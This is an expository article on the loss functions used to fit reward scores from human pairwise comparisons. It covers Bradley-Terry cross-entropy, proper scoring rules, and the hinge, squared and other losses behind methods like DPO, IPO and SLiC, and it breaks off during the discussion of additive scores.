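# Choosing the loss function when learning from human comparisons: cross-entropy and its alternatives

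## What is being fitted when a model learns from human comparisons?

Learning from human comparisons is a way of training AI systems on judgements such as "this answer is better than that one". A person sees a prompt and two responses, usually both written by a language model, and picks one. An algorithm then uses thousands of these choices to fit a score, a function that gives each response a number, with higher numbers for responses that people would tend to pick. Companies that build chat assistants train them this way, partly because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to specify one. Fitting the score requires a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each comparison based on which response the score ranked higher and by how much. Training adjusts the score to reduce the total penalty. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, but statistics and machine learning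 offer several others, and they do not all produce the same score.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Each record holds a prompt, the response a person preferred and the one they rejected. It doesn't include a grade or a measure of how strong the preference was. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used 64,000 such records, with Reddit posts as prompts and summaries from several models as responses. We write r(y) for the score of a response y (the score also depends on the prompt, which the notation leaves out) and z for the score difference, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A positive z means that the scores rank the two responses as the person did.

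People contradict one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so a fitted score needs some way to account for choices that go against it. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by assuming that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The S-shaped function σ is the sigmoid. It is the link function here, meaning the increasing function that turns a score difference into a predicted probability.

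Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The model then predicts that people choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose B. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 either way.

One justification for the formula assumes that each response has a fixed underlying reward, that random noise is added whenever a person judges it, and that the person picks the response with the larger total. Economists call this a random utility model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward fitting in these terms and notes that different assumptions about the noise lead to different objectives. For instance, normally distributed noise gives an S-curve slightly different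 from the sigmoid. The sigmoid is therefore an assumption about how people choose, which the data may not support.

### Likelihood, cross-entropy and logistic loss

Papers in this field describe the standard fit under three names. They are one objective:

- Maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the product of σ(z) over all the comparisons as large as possible.
- Cross-entropy: take minus the logarithm of that product, which turns it into the sum of −log σ(z), and make the sum as small as possible.
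- Logistic loss: substitute σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the same sum becomes the sum of log(1 + exp(−z)).

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) describes maximum likelihood as "also known as" cross-entropy minimisation, and treating the two names as synonyms is typical.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let raters mark two options as equally good, and split the label for a tie equally between the two choices. They left out pairs that a rater could not compare. In the example above, the loss for a tie would be (0.31 + 1.31) / 2 = 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

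Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that cross-entropy is under-specified without a formula for the probability of each choice. They kept the loss and the sigmoid but changed the inputs. Their subjects compared short stretches of behaviour in a grid world. Earlier work had scored such a stretch by the rewards collected along it, whereas Knox and colleagues scored it by how far it fell short of optimal decision-making, which predicted the human choices better. Modelling what people respond to is therefore a separate decision from choosing the penalty for a wrong prediction, although people often refer to both as "the Bradley-Terry loss".

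### Only differences in score are identified

Adding 10 to every score changes no predicted probability, because the 10 cancels in each difference. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. They also cannot put responses to different prompts on a common scale, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) define two sets of scores as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent scores give identical preference probabilities. If one response scores 3 on its prompt and another scores 1 on a different prompt, this doesn't show that the first response is better. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero before using them.

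Scaling up the scores changes the predicted preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 predict that the higher-scored item is preferred with probability 0.73, and scores of 4 and 2 predict 0.88. The model therefore fixes the size of the gaps between scores, but only relative to how inconsistent the raters are. A wide gap in quality judged by erratic raters can produce the same data as a narrow gap judged by steady ones. Knox and colleagues leave out a separate parameter for the raters' randomness because rescaling the reward has the same effect.

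### Comparison as classification

Nothing so far requires the logistic loss, and the alternatives are easiest to see if we treat the task as binary classification, which means sorting inputs into two classes. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. The input is an ordered pair of responses (A, B), and the label is +1 if the person chose A and −1 if the person chose B. The classifier's output is r(A) − r(B), and the loss depends on the label times the output, which is again the score difference z. Swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the label and the output, so z stays the same, and randomly shuffling the order within each pair doesn't change the fit.

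A classifier of pairs could instead read both responses together and return any verdict. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained such a network, which outputs the letter A or B. They had to shuffle the pairs to remove positional bias, because the network isn't guaranteed to reverse its verdict when the responses swap places. Reading both responses at once may help accuracy. Zhao and colleagues got 73.23% on held-out comparisons from a network of this type and 71.34% from one that scored single summaries. However, the second network had learned to label individual summaries "Good" or "Bad" and had never trained on score differences, so the two-point gap is weak evidence about how much using score differences reduces accuracy.

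Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, argue that the reason for keeping the difference form lies less in the Bradley-Terry model than in the next stage of training, which maximises a reward and so needs one number per response. Giving each response one number means committing to a single ranking of all the responses.

The natural penalty for a classifier would be to count its errors, scoring 1 if z is negative and 0 if it is positive. This count is flat except for a jump at zero, so it doesn't show a training method that works by small adjustments which way to adjust. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother substitute. The seven losses below are the ones that matter for preference data, with their values at z = 1 and z = −1, the two outcomes of the worked example, and at z = 0, where the scores are equal.

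| Loss | As a function of z | z = 1 | z = 0 | z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Exponential | exp(−z) | 0.37 | 1 | 2.72 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(z))² | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

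Several of these losses are easier to read in terms of p = σ(z), the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the observed choice. The logistic loss is −log p, and the exponential loss is (1 − p)/p, the odds against that choice. The sigmoid loss is 1 − p. The Savage loss is (1 − p)², the squared error of the predicted probability, which forecasters call the Brier loss. The squared loss in the table instead compares the score difference z with a target of 1, so it is 4 at z = −1 and also at z = 3, where the score difference strongly favors the person's choice. Only some of the seven losses are strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one.

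The first four losses are convex (they never curve downwards) and grow without limit as z becomes more negative. The last three never exceed 1. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss in a table of convex losses, but that must be a mistake, because a convex function that stays between two bounds over the whole line has to be constant. Liu and colleagues use "sigmoid-norm" to mean the logistic loss, which has a sigmoid inside the logarithm, not the bounded sigmoid loss above.

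### Where the losses came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons, but Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s for computing tournament results. The Elo rating used in chess is a version of the model. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so each result moves the ratings in the direction that makes that result more probable.

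Ranking researchers, many interested in web search, later tried other losses on the same score differences. RankSVM used the hinge loss from support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. RankBoost used the exponential loss from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues proposed the logistic loss on pairs for RankNet, a neural network, and called it "a simple probabilistic cost function".

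Christiano and colleagues brought the logistic version to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their raters compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The system fitted a reward to those choices by cross-entropy and trained an agent to maximise that reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. Knox and colleagues list many later works that use the same loss, up to OpenAI's language models of 2022. This loss is still the norm. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the classical pipeline as typically maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

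### Two uses of the fit

In that pipeline the score is a separate network, the reward model. Developers often start from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers and add a final layer that outputs a single number. After fitting it to the comparisons they freeze it, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores. A second term in the objective holds the language model back:

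maximise (average score of the model's responses) − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

The reference model is the language model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's own responses, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to a response. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. In the optimal solution, π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the response's score. For the pair with scores 2 and 1, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1 and by a factor of about 22,000 if β is 0.1. Policy optimisation can therefore magnify errors that look minor when the reward is fitted, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns.

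Direct training skips the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues took the closed form and solved it for the score:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would take a great deal of computation because it involves a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the score difference. The remaining term, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), is the implicit reward, and it replaces the score in the loss. Suppose training has made the preferred response four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected response half as likely. With β at 0.1, z is 0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5) = 0.21, and the predicted preference is 0.55. Before training, the two models are identical, so z is zero for every pair.

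Tang and colleagues observed that any classification loss can be used here, and that three well-known methods differ mainly in which one they use. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, uses the logistic loss. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduced Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which uses the squared loss. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which Zhao and colleagues adapted to human feedback, uses the hinge loss.

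The correspondence is exact for IPO, up to notation. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the original loss as the squared distance between the difference of log-ratios and a target of 1/(2τ), where τ is IPO's own coefficient on the KL term. Setting β = 2τ turns this into (z − 1)², apart from a constant factor. The correspondence is looser for SLiC. The hinge in Zhao and colleagues' version acts on the plain log-probabilities of the two responses, with no reference model inside it. A separate term rewards the model for assigning high probability to a target text, which keeps it near its starting point without a second copy of the network in memory. Liu and colleagues therefore call SLiC "almost" a support vector machine, and they built the variant that puts the reference model inside the hinge. Tang and colleagues' formula for SLiC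 is that variant, without the extra term, so two experiments that both report results for "SLiC" may have trained on different objectives.

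## What must a loss satisfy for its minimum to be the true preference probability?

If 70 out of every 100 people would choose response A over response B, a score r fitted to such comparisons should predict a preference of 0.7 for A. Let p be the true probability that people choose A, and let q be the model's prediction, which under the Bradley-Terry model is σ(r(A) − r(B)). People often require the loss to behave like a distance between p and q, meaning it should never be negative and should be zero only when p and q are equal.

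This would be enough if the training data listed p for every pair, but a preference record holds only one person's choice. If p were listed, the average loss could not fall below zero, and it would reach zero only if every prediction was right. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026), a paper on the geometry of neural classifiers, states two conditions that such an argument needs. The model must be able to represent the true probabilities, and training must reach the lowest possible loss. If p were listed and both conditions held, minimizing |p − q|, its square or any other distance would give q = p.

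### Learning from single choices

Let the label y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B. The loss can only compare q with y, and its average over many people is

p × (loss when y = 1) + (1 − p) × (loss when y = 0)

A flexible model learns whichever q minimizes this average. The requirement above, that the loss be zero when q equals the label, doesn't determine that q, because no single q can equal a label that is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0.

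The absolute error |y − q| meets the requirement but gives the wrong answer. With p = 0.7, its average is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A model trained this way would predict that everybody prefers A. The Brier loss (y − q)² also meets the requirement, and its average is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest at q = p, or 0.7 in this example.

| Prediction q | Average absolute error | Average Brier loss | Average cross-entropy |
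|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 (true) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Minimizing the average absolute error doesn't recover the preference probability p because the minimizer is the median of the labels. If most labels are 1, the median is 1, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The mean, which is p, minimizes the average squared error. With a sigmoid link, the absolute error is the bounded sigmoid loss, so that loss can't recover a probability of 0.7 either, although it still ranks A above B.

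*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) points out a related weakness of classification accuracy, which is that it depends only on which option the model favours. A reward model that predicts 0.51 for our pair has the same expected accuracy, 70%, as one that predicts 0.7 or 0.99. Zhao and colleagues compared their two networks by accuracy, so their results don't show whether either network's probabilities were right.

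### The floor under cross-entropy

The average cross-entropy is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). If we subtract the value of this expression at q = p and add it back, the average splits into two parts:

average cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H(p) is the entropy of p. It measures how much people disagree about the pair, and training can't change it. KL(p, q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q, which is never negative and is zero only when q = p. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest at the true probability, where it equals H(p) rather than zero. For p = 0.7, this minimum is 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The excess loss, which is cross-entropy minus H(p), is zero when q = p.

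The lowest possible loss depends on how much people disagree, which affects how to read a training curve. A model that gives all responses the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, perfect training lowers the loss only to 0.611, so a curve that drops by 0.08 and then flattens may come from an excellent model. If people instead split 95 to 5, the lowest possible loss is 0.199, and a model whose loss flattens at 0.61 has learned little.

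For a real dataset, the floor is the average entropy over its pairs, and estimating it directly requires several people to judge the same pair. Comparing two models doesn't require this estimate. They share a floor when tested on the same held-out comparisons, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. The training loss can fall below the floor because a large network can memorise individual choices without getting better at predicting new ones.

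In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models as reward models and took the probabilities of a much larger reward model as the truth, so they could compute cross-entropy against known values of p. The small models ended with losses of about 0.57, not far below the 0.693 of a constant score, yet they ranked 93% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly. A second experiment varied the share of ties in the training data. Without any ties, one model had a loss of 6.48 and an accuracy of 93.6%. A loss that high with such accurate rankings means that the predicted probabilities were far too extreme. When every training pair was a tie, both models ended at 0.693, the same loss as a constant score.

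### Strictly proper losses

A loss is proper if predicting the true probability, q = p, always gives the lowest average loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. Accuracy, treated as a loss, is proper but not strictly proper, because many other predictions do as well as the true probability. Absolute error isn't proper. Panahi and colleagues prove that cross-entropy and the Brier loss are both strictly proper for two or more outcomes.

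*Proper Calibeating* (2026) notes that a loss is proper exactly when its excess loss is never negative. So the excess loss should be non-negative, and zero only when the predicted probability equals the true one. The loss itself doesn't have to meet either condition.

Small changes to a strictly proper loss can move its minimum away from the true probability. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) weights cross-entropy by w₁ on an outcome with probability p and by w₀ on the alternative. The best prediction becomes w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)), which equals p only if the weights are equal or p is 0 or 1. A similar shift can occur with preference data when each comparison's loss is multiplied by the strength of the rater's preference. Suppose the 70% who choose A call it "significantly better", which counts three times, and the 30% who choose B call it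 "slightly better", which counts once. The fitted probability of A is then 2.1/2.4, or 0.875, rather than the 0.7 share of people who prefer A, though a developer may want strong preferences to count for more.

### Savage's characterisation

In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage worked out the general form of proper losses. For a fixed prediction q, the average loss is p times the loss under one outcome plus (1 − p) times the loss under the other, so its plot against the true probability p is a straight line. Let H(p) be the lowest average loss possible at each p, which for cross-entropy is the entropy. If the loss is strictly proper, the line for prediction q touches the curve H at p = q and lies above it everywhere else. Because H lies below all its tangent lines, it is concave, which means that it bends downwards.

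The excess loss is the vertical gap between the line and the curve. With G = −H, which is convex, the gap is

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q)

where G′ is the slope of G. An expression of this form is called a Bregman divergence, and G is its generator. The result also runs the other way. As *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) puts it, a differentiable loss on predicted probabilities is strictly proper if and only if its excess loss is a Bregman divergence. Any strictly convex G therefore gives a usable loss, which we can read off from the two ends of the line:

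loss if the person chose A = −G(q) − (1 − q)G′(q)

loss if the person chose B = −G(q) + qG′(q)

For cross-entropy, G(q) = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is the negative entropy. Its slope is log(q/(1 − q)). Substituting these into the two formulas gives −log q for the first and −log(1 − q) for the second. The divergence D(p, q) is KL(p, q).

The Brier loss comes from G(q) = q² − q, whose slope is 2q − 1. The two losses are (1 − q)² and q², and the divergence is (p − q)². No generator gives the divergence |p − q|, because |p − q| has a corner wherever p = q. G would then need a corner at every point between 0 and 1, which is impossible for a convex function.

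Properness concerns only the penalty on a predicted probability, so it does not depend on the sigmoid. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this separation of loss and link function in *DPO Unchained*. They argue that Direct Preference Optimization takes its loss from Savage's theory and its link from Bradley and Terry's model of choice, and that a designer can change either one without losing the other's guarantees.

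### Choosing among proper losses

Infinitely many losses are strictly proper. Their expected values are all minimized at the true probability, but they penalize errors differently. *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) describes each loss by a weight function, the second derivative of G. For small errors, the excess loss is about half the weight times (p − q)². The weight is constant for the Brier loss. For cross-entropy it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows very large near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.50 adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss, and so does predicting 0.99 when the truth is 0.98. Under cross-entropy, the first error adds 0.0002 nats and the second adds 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

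Other weights are possible. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models to forecast events with five different proper rules as the reward, two of which used a beta distribution as the weight to concentrate on a chosen range of probabilities. The paper notes that the rules share an optimum but can give different learning signals when training is finite. For preference data, the weight should also be symmetric around 0.5, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Of the two beta weights, only Beta(8,8) meets this condition; Beta(2,8) doesn't.

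One argument for cross-entropy as the default is that a small excess cross-entropy guarantees a small excess in many other losses. *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) proves that a constant multiple of the KL divergence bounds a broad class of other Bregman divergences from above. For two outcomes and the Brier loss the constant is one half, so the excess Brier loss, (p − q)², is never more than half the excess cross-entropy, KL(p, q). No multiple of the Brier loss bounds cross-entropy in the same way. If p is 0.7 and q approaches 1, the excess Brier loss approaches 0.09 while the KL divergence grows without limit. Whether that severity is an advantage depends on the data, because a single mistaken label can produce a very large penalty. *Proper Calibeating* leaves the logarithmic loss out of its main results because that loss can be infinite.

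Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, build a family of losses for direct training by applying Bregman divergences to odds instead of probabilities. Let R = exp(−z) be the model's odds against the observed choice, where z is the score difference. The true odds, (1 − p)/p, are unknown, but they appear in the divergence only as a multiplier on a function of R. Averaging that product over the cases where people choose A gives the same result as averaging the function alone over the cases where they choose B. Kim and colleagues can therefore replace the unknown term with the same function computed with the two responses swapped, and compute the loss from single choices alone.

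One generator in this family gives log(1 + R), which is the logistic loss. Another gives R + log R, or exp(−z) − z. This loss can be negative (at z = 3 it is about −2.95), but its average is still lowest when σ(z) = p. A loss therefore doesn't need a lower bound of zero for its minimum to be correct. The bound does matter when everyone agrees about a pair, because this loss then decreases without limit as z grows.

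### Rankings of several responses

When raters pick the best of several responses or rank them all, there are three or more possible outcomes. Log loss is then essentially the only proper loss that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that happened.

The proof is short if we assume the loss is smooth. Let ℓ(q) be the penalty when the observed outcome had predicted probability q. The average loss is then the sum of pᵢℓ(qᵢ) over the outcomes, where pᵢ is the true probability of outcome i and qᵢ is the predicted one. If this average is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, then moving a little predicted probability from one outcome to another must not change it to first order at that point, so pᵢℓ′(pᵢ) is the same for every outcome. With three outcomes, any two positive probabilities a and b that sum to less than 1 can occur together, so aℓ′(a) = bℓ′(b). The same equality holds for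 larger a and b, because we can compare each with a small third value. So tℓ′(t) is constant, and ℓ(t) is a multiple of −log t plus a constant.

With two outcomes, the condition only relates a to 1 − a, so many more losses satisfy it. The Brier loss, ℓ(q) = (1 − q)², is one of them because a(1 − a) stays the same when a and 1 − a are swapped. Gans also observes that requiring a loss to depend only on the observed outcome doesn't single out one loss in the binary case. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't favor cross-entropy over the Brier loss when the data are pairs.

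For a full ranking, cross-entropy needs only the probability of the order that the rater gave, whereas the Brier loss includes the square of the probability of every possible order. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders. A standard model, Plackett-Luce, generates a ranking by choosing the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of a ranking is therefore a product with one simple term per choice, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. A developer who prefers another proper loss can split the ranking into pairs and apply the loss to each pair. Under Plackett-Luce, every pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the target is still correct, but the pairs from one ranking aren't independent evidence.

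### Graded labels

Some datasets record how strongly a rater prefers a response, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", and an AI judge can supply a probability. The label y can then be any number from 0 to 1, and cross-entropy becomes −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q). This is linear in y, so for a given q its average depends only on the average label. Liu, Pan and colleagues build their method on this fact. If the graded labels average to the true probability, any model's expected loss is the same as it would be with single choices. For example, if p = 0.8, 40% of the labels could be ties (0.5) and 60% could be clear wins for A (1).

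The Brier loss has the same optimum under such labels, because its only nonlinear term in y, y², doesn't involve q. If each label is exactly p, the Brier loss can reach zero, but the minimum cross-entropy is still the entropy of p, so switching to exact probabilities shouldn't lower the cross-entropy curve.

Graded labels are less noisy, so a model can learn more from a finite dataset. To test this, Liu, Pan and colleagues converted the large reward model's probabilities into labels with two, three or five levels, each constructed to have the right mean, and also trained on the probabilities themselves. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset hardly changed. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with exact probabilities. The other model's accuracy rose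 from 82.4% to 87.0%. However, in the experiment that varied the share of ties, adding some ties had no consistent effect on RewardBench accuracy.

The experiment doesn't test whether human grades have the right mean. If 70% of people would choose A when forced to, but all of them mark the pair as a tie when allowed, the labels average 0.5, so the model predicts 0.5 instead of 0.7. To fix this, Liu, Pan and colleagues propose instructions telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree, but raters may not be able to estimate that percentage.

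Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object to assigning such numbers by hand. They call the values used in earlier work (0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths of preference) arbitrary, and propose ordinal regression instead. The model places a threshold between each grade and the next on the line of possible score differences, and predicts the probability of each grade from where z falls relative to the thresholds. Training fits the thresholds and scores together by minimising the negative log probability of the observed grade. This loss is cross-entropy with one outcome per grade, so it's strictly proper for the grades, provided that the threshold model can represent how people use them.

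Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned thresholds with fixed soft labels on three language models and two datasets with seven grades. With thresholds placed symmetrically around zero, their method had a higher RewardBench average in five of the six combinations, though one of those differences was only 0.807 to 0.805. In the sixth, soft labels scored higher, 0.807 to 0.768. The case for learned thresholds is stronger when raters use the scale in an unexpected way, because the thresholds can adjust and fixed soft labels can't. When the researchers shifted labels by one grade, their method's averages stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even with every label shifted, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

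### When other divergences become usable

If a label supplies p itself, then, as before, any distance between p and q will do. In *f-PO*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024) use this to train language models with f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the divergence is the average of f(model probability / target probability) over the target distribution. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives KL(p, q), which Han and colleagues call the reverse KL because they write the model first. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(q, p). In the full version of their method, a reward model supplies the target probability for each pair.

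The excess loss of a proper loss has to be a Bregman divergence. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Measures* that the KL divergence is the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence. So the excess loss of a proper loss on single choices can't be any f-divergence other than KL.

Han and colleagues nevertheless offer a version for data without probabilities. It sets the target to 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the other, where ε is a small constant. With f(u) = −log u, the optimum approaches p as ε shrinks. With f(u) = u log u, the average over people is lowest when

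log(q/(1 − q)) = (2p − 1) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

For p = 0.7, the prediction is 0.71 if ε is 0.1, 0.86 if ε is 0.01 and 0.94 if ε is 0.001. The constant ε is meant to avoid numerical problems, but its value determines how strong the preference appears.

Kim and colleagues make the same criticism using Jeffrey's divergence, another member of the family, simplified by dropping ε. Their equation for its optimum can't be right, because it would give a prediction of 0.35 for an even split. Their conclusion still holds, because minimising the average loss directly gives a prediction of 0.62 when the true probability is 0.7. Using a reward model's probabilities as targets avoids this problem, but the language model then learns any errors in them.

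## Which losses recover how strongly people prefer, and which only the order?

Training on comparisons adjusts z, the difference between the scores of responses A and B. A link function converts z into a predicted probability. If people prefer A to B with probability p, the z that minimizes the expected loss depends on which loss we use. For some losses, we can calculate p from that z. Other losses have the same minimizing z whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A, so they recover only which response the majority prefers.

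### One pair on its own

Suppose first that z can take any value for each pair, regardless of the other pairs. Write φ for the loss as a function of z. The loss is φ(z) when a person chooses A and φ(−z) when they choose B, so the average is

pφ(z) + (1 − p)φ(−z)

If φ is smooth, the slope of this average is zero at the minimum, so p/(1 − p) = φ′(−z)/φ′(z). For the logistic loss, the right side is exp(z), so the best z is log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the preference. For the exponential loss, it is exp(2z), so the best z is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, it is (1 + z)/(1 − z), so the best z is 2p − 1.

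The hinge loss has corners, so we look at its average directly. For z between −1 and 1, the average is 1 − (2p − 1)z, a straight line. If p is above one half, the line falls until z reaches 1. Beyond 1, the people who chose A add no loss, while those who chose B add more and more. The minimum is therefore at z = 1, whatever the size of the majority.

The table gives the best z for pairs where most people prefer A.

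| Loss | Best z | p = 0.51 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | How to get p back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.040 | 0.847 | 2.197 | σ(z) |
| Savage | log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.040 | 0.847 | 2.197 | σ(z) |
| Exponential | ½ log(p/(1 − p)) | 0.020 | 0.424 | 1.099 | σ(2z) |
| Squared | 2p − 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (1 + z)/2 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Ramp | anything from 1 up | ≥ 1 | ≥ 1 | ≥ 1 | impossible |
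| Sigmoid | no finite value | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | impossible |

The last column matters because people tend to apply the sigmoid to any score difference. With the exponential loss, this turns a true preference probability of 0.7 into 0.60. With the hinge loss, it gives 0.73 regardless of how large the majority is.

The ramp and sigmoid losses are symmetric, meaning that φ(z) + φ(−z) is a constant K. Their average loss is therefore (2p − 1)φ(z) + (1 − p)K. If p is above one half, this is lowest where φ is lowest, whatever the exact value of p, so no symmetric loss can recover p.

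### Calibration and probability estimation

All seven losses rank the majority's choice higher when each pair's z can be set independently. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe studied this property, called classification calibration, in 2006. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every p other than one half, any z that is zero or has the wrong sign leaves the average loss above its lowest possible value.

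A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at z = 0 with a negative slope there. This condition is enough because the average loss has slope (2p − 1)φ′(0) at z = 0. If p is above one half, that slope is negative, so the minimum lies to the right of zero.

The loss max(0, −z) is not calibrated. It penalises a pair only when the scores rank it wrongly, and its slope jumps at z = 0. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, its average is lowest at z = 0, so minimising it gives both items the same score and doesn't recover even the order. Zhou and colleagues list it as the limiting case of the loss in RRHF, a 2023 method that trains language models on ranked responses. Moving the jump to z = 1 gives the hinge loss, which is calibrated.

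Recovering p is a stronger requirement, which Nishimori and colleagues call class probability estimation. They list the logistic, exponential and squared losses as meeting it, and the hinge, ramp and sigmoid losses as failing it.

### Why the size of the score difference matters

Calibration is enough for picking the better of two responses, but when developers train a model against the score, the size of the score difference z also matters. The optimal model under the KL penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(z/β). With β at 0.1 and a logistic fit, a 51% majority multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a 70% majority by about 4,800. With a hinge fit, both majorities multiply them by about 22,000, so a nearly even split changes the model as much as a clear preference does.

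A constant factor in z doesn't matter because adjusting β can cancel it. The exponential loss gives half the score differences of the logistic loss, so halving β with the exponential loss produces the same model as the logistic loss. No choice of β makes the squared loss match the logistic one, because going from a 70% to a 90% majority multiplies the logistic score difference by 2.6 and the squared one by 2.

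Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a score is rank-preserving, meaning that it puts one response above another whenever the true reward does, the optimal model has a higher average true reward than the reference model. The proof assumes that the responses aren't all equally good and that the reference model gives each one some probability. Let W be the trained model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, and let R be the response's true reward. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance of R and W under the reference model. W is larger for responses with higher scores, so if the scores follow the true order, R and W rise together and the covariance is positive. This guarantees only that the gain is above zero. The size of the gain, and how far the model moves from the reference to get it, depend on the sizes of the score differences.

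### Scores have to add up

So far each pair has had its own z, but a reward model gives each response a single score. The score difference between A and C must therefore equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add, so they prefer A to C with probability σ(0.847 + 0.847) = 0.845. The logistic loss for each pair is lowest when the score difference z equals the log-odds, so a single set of scores minimizes the loss on all three pairs and the fit recovers every probability. The Savage and exponential losses also recover the probabilities, since their minima are at the log-odds and half the log-odds, respectively.

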